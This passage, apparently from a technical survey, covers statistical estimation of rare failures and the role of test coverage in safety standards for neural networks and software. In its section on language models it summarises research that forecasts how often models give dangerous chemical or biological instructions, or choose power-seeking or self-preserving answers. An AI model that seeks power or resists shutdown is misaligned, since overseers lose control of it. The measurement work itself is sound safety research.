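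For kinds of any size, the failure probability satisfies

$$\lambda\ \le\ M+\sum_{i\ \text{seen}}p_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate within kind $i$. Finer kinds tend to be more homogeneous, so checking one example tells the tester more about the rest, but they raise the missing mass $M$. Coarser kinds lower $M$ and leave more failures inside the sum. Suppose 1,000 road images fall into 60 combinations of weather, light and road type, two of which occur once. The estimate of $M$ is only 0.2%, but if the network fails on 5% of images within the combinations already seen, $\lambda$ is about 5%.

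A tester can use a distance between inputs to set how broad each kind is. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to continuous data by counting the sample points that lie farther than a chosen radius $r$ from all the others. The fraction of such points estimates the probability that the next point will lie farther than $r$ from every point in the sample. For images, the distance could be based on visual features. But the tester still has to choose $r$ and show that the network is reliably right within that distance of a correctly labelled image.

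In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into kinds, and estimated the total probability of kinds with fewer than a given number of examples. This estimate rose each time the definition of a kind became finer. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Under a still finer definition, kinds with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the estimated probability.

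They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and see this as evidence that the problem is general. But the figure depends heavily on sample size, because 275 admissions can provide five examples each for at most 55 codes.

Their recordings also overlap by half, so a rare movement tends to appear in two neighbouring recordings. Fewer kinds then appear exactly once, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. The error is larger for video, where a strange scene that lasts one second fills 30 frames. If every scene lasts that long, no kind appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero. Taking one clip from each drive, as in operational testing, avoids most of this error.

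### When a fuzzer adapts its inputs

Good–Turing also requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same, but greybox fuzzers, the most widely used kind, change it by design. They save any input that reaches new code and create later inputs by altering the saved ones. Suppose an input must pass three checks to cause a crash, and a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each. An input made from the original file then has a one in a billion chance of causing the crash. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that passes the first check, the chance for inputs made from it rises to one in a million, and after the second check to one in 1,000.

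A greybox fuzzer uses the results of earlier tests to generate new inputs, so the distribution of its inputs changes during a campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting bias in risk estimates adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk that further testing would reveal an error. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk falls to a target might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down to that target.

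Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only items seen exactly once since the fuzzer saved its latest new input, or one of the few before it. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Lee and Böhme later tested both on eight programs, along with a version of Mean Local that counts runs instead of items.

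| Estimator | Typical error in the chance of reaching new code |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting runs | about 30 times too high |

(These factors come from averaging the errors on a logarithmic scale.)

Mean Local is the safer choice for deciding when to stop, but an error of this size wastes a lot of testing. The error arises partly because the method gives a high default value to saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't yet used.

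Coverage-guided generators for neural networks, such as DeepHunter, also save inputs that raise coverage and mutate them to make new ones, so their output has the same bias. An assessor who wants to estimate the missing mass in operation should instead take a random sample of operational inputs.

### Extrapolating rare failures of language models

Good–Turing estimation doesn't account for how close a run came to failing. With a language model, testers can often measure how close, because the model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. A request that gets a refusal 999 times in 1,000 may get dangerous instructions the other time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the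 highest in a much larger deployment.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$\ln\frac1n=a\,\psi+b,\qquad \psi=-\ln\!\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect this straight line. The program fits it to the ten highest values in the test and extends it. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 10 in a million. The line then predicts about 68 in a million for one query in 10,000, and 340 in a million for one in 100,000.

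The main experiment tested Claude models from 2024 on generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It compared the paper's method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the values of $\psi$. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
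|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the first row, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. That is a clear improvement, but a 95% upper bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time.

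The last row matters because many small risks add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

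The forecasts extend to at most three orders of magnitude more queries than were tested, and they assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would break that assumption. The method also requires the tester to name the behaviour in advance, whereas Good–Turing estimation allows for kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought of.

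In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on a simpler task with known answers. They gave three small language models random text from eight precisely defined distributions and asked how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice. They ran 4.3 billion inputs per model and distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. If a token never appears in that many random runs, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of about 5 in 100,000, which is higher than the true probability of any selected token.

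One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more likely and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution, much as DeepEST does. It fails if the search finds no input that produces the token. The other approach extrapolates from the network's activations. Its best version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real samples yield $n^2$ artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent.

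They scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1$$

Lower losses are better, and an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest average loss, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling. But many estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

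Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this adjustment by using a score that stays finite at zero, and introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the stage before, the event has a probability of one in a billion, but no single stage is hard to sample. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally serious, this method beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were treated as much more serious, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety assessor would rather overestimate the probability, but would still need to know how often the estimate falls below the true value before using it as an upper bound.

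## How standards and safety cases use coverage

Aviation guidance has specified modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical airborne software since the early 1990s, and that software has an excellent safety record. This is the best argument for coverage from established practice. But aviation engineers use coverage to check their tests and requirements against the code, and don't convert it into a failure probability.

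### What MC/DC does for aircraft software

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as guidance for developing airborne software. Each program has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage (similar to branch coverage), and level A adds MC/DC.

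Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure which parts of the code those tests have exercised and investigate any gap. Suppose a requirement calls for an alarm when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The programmer has written the decision "(below 500 feet and gear up) or switch on", and the tester derives three tests from the requirement:

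| Test | Below 500 feet | Gear up | Switch on | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | true | false | false | silent |
| 3 | false | true | false | silent |

All three results are correct. The tests execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision, so statement and decision coverage are 100%. MC/DC is incomplete because no test shows that the switch can change the outcome. An engineer has to find out why the switch is there. If a requirement for it exists, the tester overlooked that requirement and a test is missing. If mechanics need the switch to check the alarm but nobody wrote that down, a requirement is missing. If a programmer left it in by mistake, the code is unintended and should be removed.

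Even for ordinary code, this check misses some faults. If the programmer typed 400 instead of 500 for an altitude threshold, tests at 100 and 1,000 feet can achieve full MC/DC without exposing the error. MC/DC also can't expose a wrong requirement that the code implements correctly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its design allowed.

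The level assigned to airborne software determines how many objectives the developer must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Meeting the level A objectives does not give engineers a failure rate to compare with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Only a few of the objectives concern coverage. The process also includes reviews, independent checks and links from each requirement to the code and tests. The good record of airborne software is evidence for the whole process, so it doesn't show how much coverage contributes.

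### Numerical targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Unlike DO-178C, it sets numerical failure targets for its four safety integrity levels (SILs). It also recommends structural coverage for software, with stricter recommendations at higher levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Coverage highly recommended |
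|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | Entry points |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Also statements |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | Also branches |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Also conditions (MC/DC) |

Expert judgement links the coverage column to the numerical targets. The standard contains no calculation showing that MC/DC delivers a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, the target in the bottom row. The target applies to a complete safety function, including its sensors and valves. Engineers can calculate the contribution of random hardware failures from the failure rates of the parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that the same fault causes a failure whenever the same conditions occur. For systematic failures, the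 standard prescribes development and testing methods according to the level, and the coverage column belongs to that part of the standard.

IEC 61508 also has an annex on statistical testing of software, which relies on failure-free operation. The zero-failure rule requires 29,956 demands without a failure, regardless of coverage, for 95% confidence that the failure probability is below the upper limit for SIL 4.

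Careful development is a reasonable substitute for an estimate of failure probability if it can leave a program with few faults or none. That is much harder to argue for a neural network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely for any real-world application because failures are too easy to find (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). But developers can estimate a network's failure probability directly, so they have less reason to rely on the development process instead.

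### Why the check fails for neurons

MC/DC is useful in the alarm example because an engineer can find out what the switch is for, which is usually impossible for a neuron. In the toy network from earlier, the three original tests leave neuron D inactive. D activates only when $a+b>1.8$, and that sum appears in no requirement, so the engineer cannot tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or D is unintended. Deleting D could change correct answers on inputs that activate it.

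If a neuron is active on half of all possible inputs, seeing it active once does not confirm that the system meets any requirement on that half. Training spreads a task such as recognising pedestrians over thousands of neurons, each of which also contributes to other answers. Bensalem and colleagues similarly write that neurons lack the clear semantics of program variables.

An inactive neuron can still help a tester find a gap in the test set. While looking for inputs that activate the neuron, the tester may discover that the set contains no photographs of snow. But the tester learns this from the photographs, and could have found the gap more directly by checking the test set against a list of weather conditions.

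Ordinary code coverage still applies to the software that runs the network. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, expects developers to follow existing guidance for that software in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). This can catch a programming error in the routine that multiplies the weights. But Pei and colleagues found that a single input may execute all of the code, so covering it can't reveal a bad set of weights.

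### Neuron coverage in car standards

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, has integrity levels from A to D. Its part on software also recommends coverage by level, and it recommends MC/DC most strongly at level D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, lists conventional structural coverage among the practices that would need special treatment if a neural network counted as a software unit.

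Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to supply that treatment. They assessed every software process requirement in ISO 26262 and adapted those that did not suit machine learning. For structural coverage, they proposed using neural network criteria chosen according to the integrity level. This fits a process that car makers and their assessors already know, but it assumes that a stricter criterion gives more assurance. A stricter criterion for ordinary code at least leads testers to examine the requirements more closely, whereas a test suite that meets a stricter criterion for a network may be no more likely to reveal a failure, as the earlier example with 100 cells showed.

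In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation*, Abrecht, Akila and colleagues (2020) at Bosch and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS examined whether high neuron coverage could show that a test set is sufficient for a network that interprets camera images. Based on experiments in computer vision, they argue that the existing metrics do not show this. They write that the link between high neuron coverage and qualities relevant to safety "remains elusive".

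### What EASA asks developers to cover

"Coverage" can refer to several different lists, and EASA's concept paper treats them differently.

| What the tests should cover | Items on the list | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Each requirement for the network | Tests for all of them |
| Neurons | Neurons, or ranges or pairs of them | Nothing in its learning-assurance objectives |
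| Data | Regions of the input space | Complete and representative training, validation and test sets |
| Operational design domain | Conditions such as altitude, weather and brightness | Test data for the whole domain, performance results for all pairs of conditions, and stable outputs throughout |

Data coverage and coverage of the operational design domain overlap but differ. A test set may cover the operating condition of rain at night but contain photographs of only one airport. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image.

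To check that data is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes and counting the examples in each. It separately requires data to be representative, meaning that the examples are independent samples from the right distribution. These requirements can conflict. One of EASA's suggested methods plots the data in two or three dimensions and treats clusters and empty areas as possible signs of incompleteness, to be corrected by thinning out the clusters or filling the gaps. If the clusters are there because some situations are common in use, thinning them out makes the test set less representative. A developer can resolve the conflict by testing rare conditions more heavily and then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs in use, as in stratified sampling. In a presentation on its research project MLEAP, EASA calls the balance between completeness and representativeness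 delicate and notes a lack of tools designed for either.

Covering all pairs of conditions takes much less work than covering all combinations. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values. Each test scene contains 45 of these pairs, and fewer than 20 well-chosen scenes can cover all 405. Such a suite would detect a failure that always occurs in snow at night, but it could easily miss one that occurs only in snow at night on a bend.

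Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a stricter measure. They divide each condition into bins and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Coverage is then

$$r_{cov}=\frac{|B_{reduced,covered}|}{|B_{reduced}|}$$

where $B_{reduced}$ is the set of remaining combinations. They accept nothing below 1. If some combinations are missing, the tester gets a list of them, runs new scenarios and calculates the score again.

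Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They use 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. That makes 6.1 million combinations for each possible previous instruction. Physical limits make many of these combinations safe. For example, the two aircraft can approach each other vertically at no more than 107 feet per second, so one that is 1,500 feet higher can't hit the other within five seconds. Excluding the safe combinations removed roughly 60% of those that had to be covered.

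This list is far more useful to a safety engineer than a list of inactive neurons, because each missing item describes a situation a pilot could recognise. But a single data point covers a bin, the formula ignores whether the network's answer is correct, and all combinations count equally. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. They refer to an older model of software faults in which a test, to reveal a fault, must run the faulty part, disturb the program's state and carry the disturbance through to a visible output, and covering a bin achieves only the first step.

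### Generalisation bounds

The EASA objective closest to a failure probability has nothing to do with coverage. Developers should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. If $E_{in}$ is the error on the training data and $E_{out}$ is the expected error in operation, the bound has the form

$$P\big(|E_{out}-E_{in}|<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

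When the error is the share of wrong answers and the data follow the operational profile, $E_{out}$ is the failure probability $\lambda$. A network with a training error of 0.1% and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 percentage points would have a $\lambda$ below 0.3%, with confidence $1-\delta$.

Statistical learning theory provides values for $\varepsilon$ that hold before any testing. EASA gives the example

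$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For a family with a VC dimension of one million and 10 million training examples, $\varepsilon$ is 55 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA recognises that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

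In the meantime, it allows developers to get a bound from a large separate test set. If that set is an independent sample from the operational profile, this is the same as operational testing, and the sample sizes calculated earlier apply. The objective sets no target for $\varepsilon$, which must come from the aircraft system's safety requirements.

### The state of the standards in December 2026

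Issue 02 of the concept paper is guidance, and the methods it suggests are only "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 for consultation until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared the two issues and found that the new one keeps the objective on generalisation bounds but splits it into one part for before testing and one for after. EASA had also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

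The international aviation standard is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, has worked on it since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

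ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in cars that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Developers look for scenarios that trigger such behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They also set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and a validation target, such as a number of driving hours without a particular kind of dangerous behaviour. The standard therefore calls for both coverage of driving scenarios and separate statistical evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It calls for developers to define safety requirements for the component, specify what its data sets must contain, and present an assurance argument. As a publicly available specification, it needed less international agreement than a full standard.

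### When full coverage settles correctness

In one special case, 100% coverage does establish that a network is correct. Christensen and colleagues studied two small collision-avoidance systems, VCAS (also called VerticalCAS) and HCAS, which tells pilots to turn left or right. Both are simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that airliners use now. Engineers compute the best instruction for each situation in advance and store it in a table. The ACAS X table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

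A Safety Net combines such a network with a short list of corrections. The developer runs the network on every situation in the table and, wherever its answer differs from the table's, adds the situation and the correct answer to the list. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
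| Situations in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

(The totals and numbers of corrections follow from the published sizes and percentages.)

The combined system agrees with the table in every listed situation. Each cell contains a single input, so it is homogeneous by definition, and the bound for homogeneous cells gives a failure probability of zero. The training set can also serve as the test set here because there are no other inputs on which the network could do worse, though this would normally be a serious mistake. A bad network would be just as correct after corrections, but it would need a longer list of them.

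The result depends on having a complete reference table, and the Safety Net reproduces any dangerous instruction the table contains. It also depends on how the table's values are spaced, because real aircraft can be at any distance or altitude and the system rounds each measurement to the nearest value. The HCAS table, for instance, has no values between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the system treats an aircraft 44,500 feet away as if it were at 48,000. The comparison proves that the system gives the table's instruction for the rounded situation, but not that this instruction is right for the real one. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring values instead of rounding.

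An earlier version by Damour and colleagues in 2021 avoided part of this problem by formally proving agreement throughout 304,000 boxes instead of at single points. The proofs covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time until the aircraft are closest.

Enumeration could work for somewhat larger systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have 1.2 billion situations in each part of its table. At 20 microseconds per situation, as for HCAS, checking each part would take about seven hours. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and no table lists the correct answer for each.

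### A coverage result in an assurance case

Most networks need an assurance case, which is an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. Huang and colleagues describe the goal of testing a network as producing tests that can support one. The developer has to attach each piece of evidence to a specific claim, which makes it easier to see what coverage contributes.

Suppose a car maker claims that its detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians that its cars encounter, with 95% confidence. Part of the case might look like this:

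| Supporting claim | Evidence | Effect on the 1 in 10,000 bound if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The test encounters are an independent random sample of those in use | Sampling plan and comparison with fleet records | No bound |
| The detector found the pedestrian in all 29,956 test encounters | Test results and a check of the labels | No bound |
| The cars run the same network that the testers ran | Version records, comparison of outputs, and MC/DC of the code that runs the network | The bound may not apply to the cars |
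| Testers examined every listed pair of operating conditions | Coverage of 405 out of 405 pairs, with results for each | None |
| Testers looked for unusual inputs missing from the test data | Neuron coverage of 94%, with a record of what they found by investigating the rest | None |

The last two rows support a claim that the developer searched thoroughly for failures, but they can't replace either of the first two. Even at 100% in both rows, coverage results alone wouldn't rule out that the car maker's detector misses one pedestrian in five on an ordinary sunny street. Neuron coverage could affect the bound only as prior evidence in a Bayesian argument, a role that the 2020 safety framework left open.

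Coverage of operating conditions still belongs in the safety case because, as Hamlet and Taylor argued, it lets a tester target catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up by chance. If one pedestrian in 100,000 is a child in snow at dusk, the detector could miss every such child and still meet the 1 in 10,000 target.
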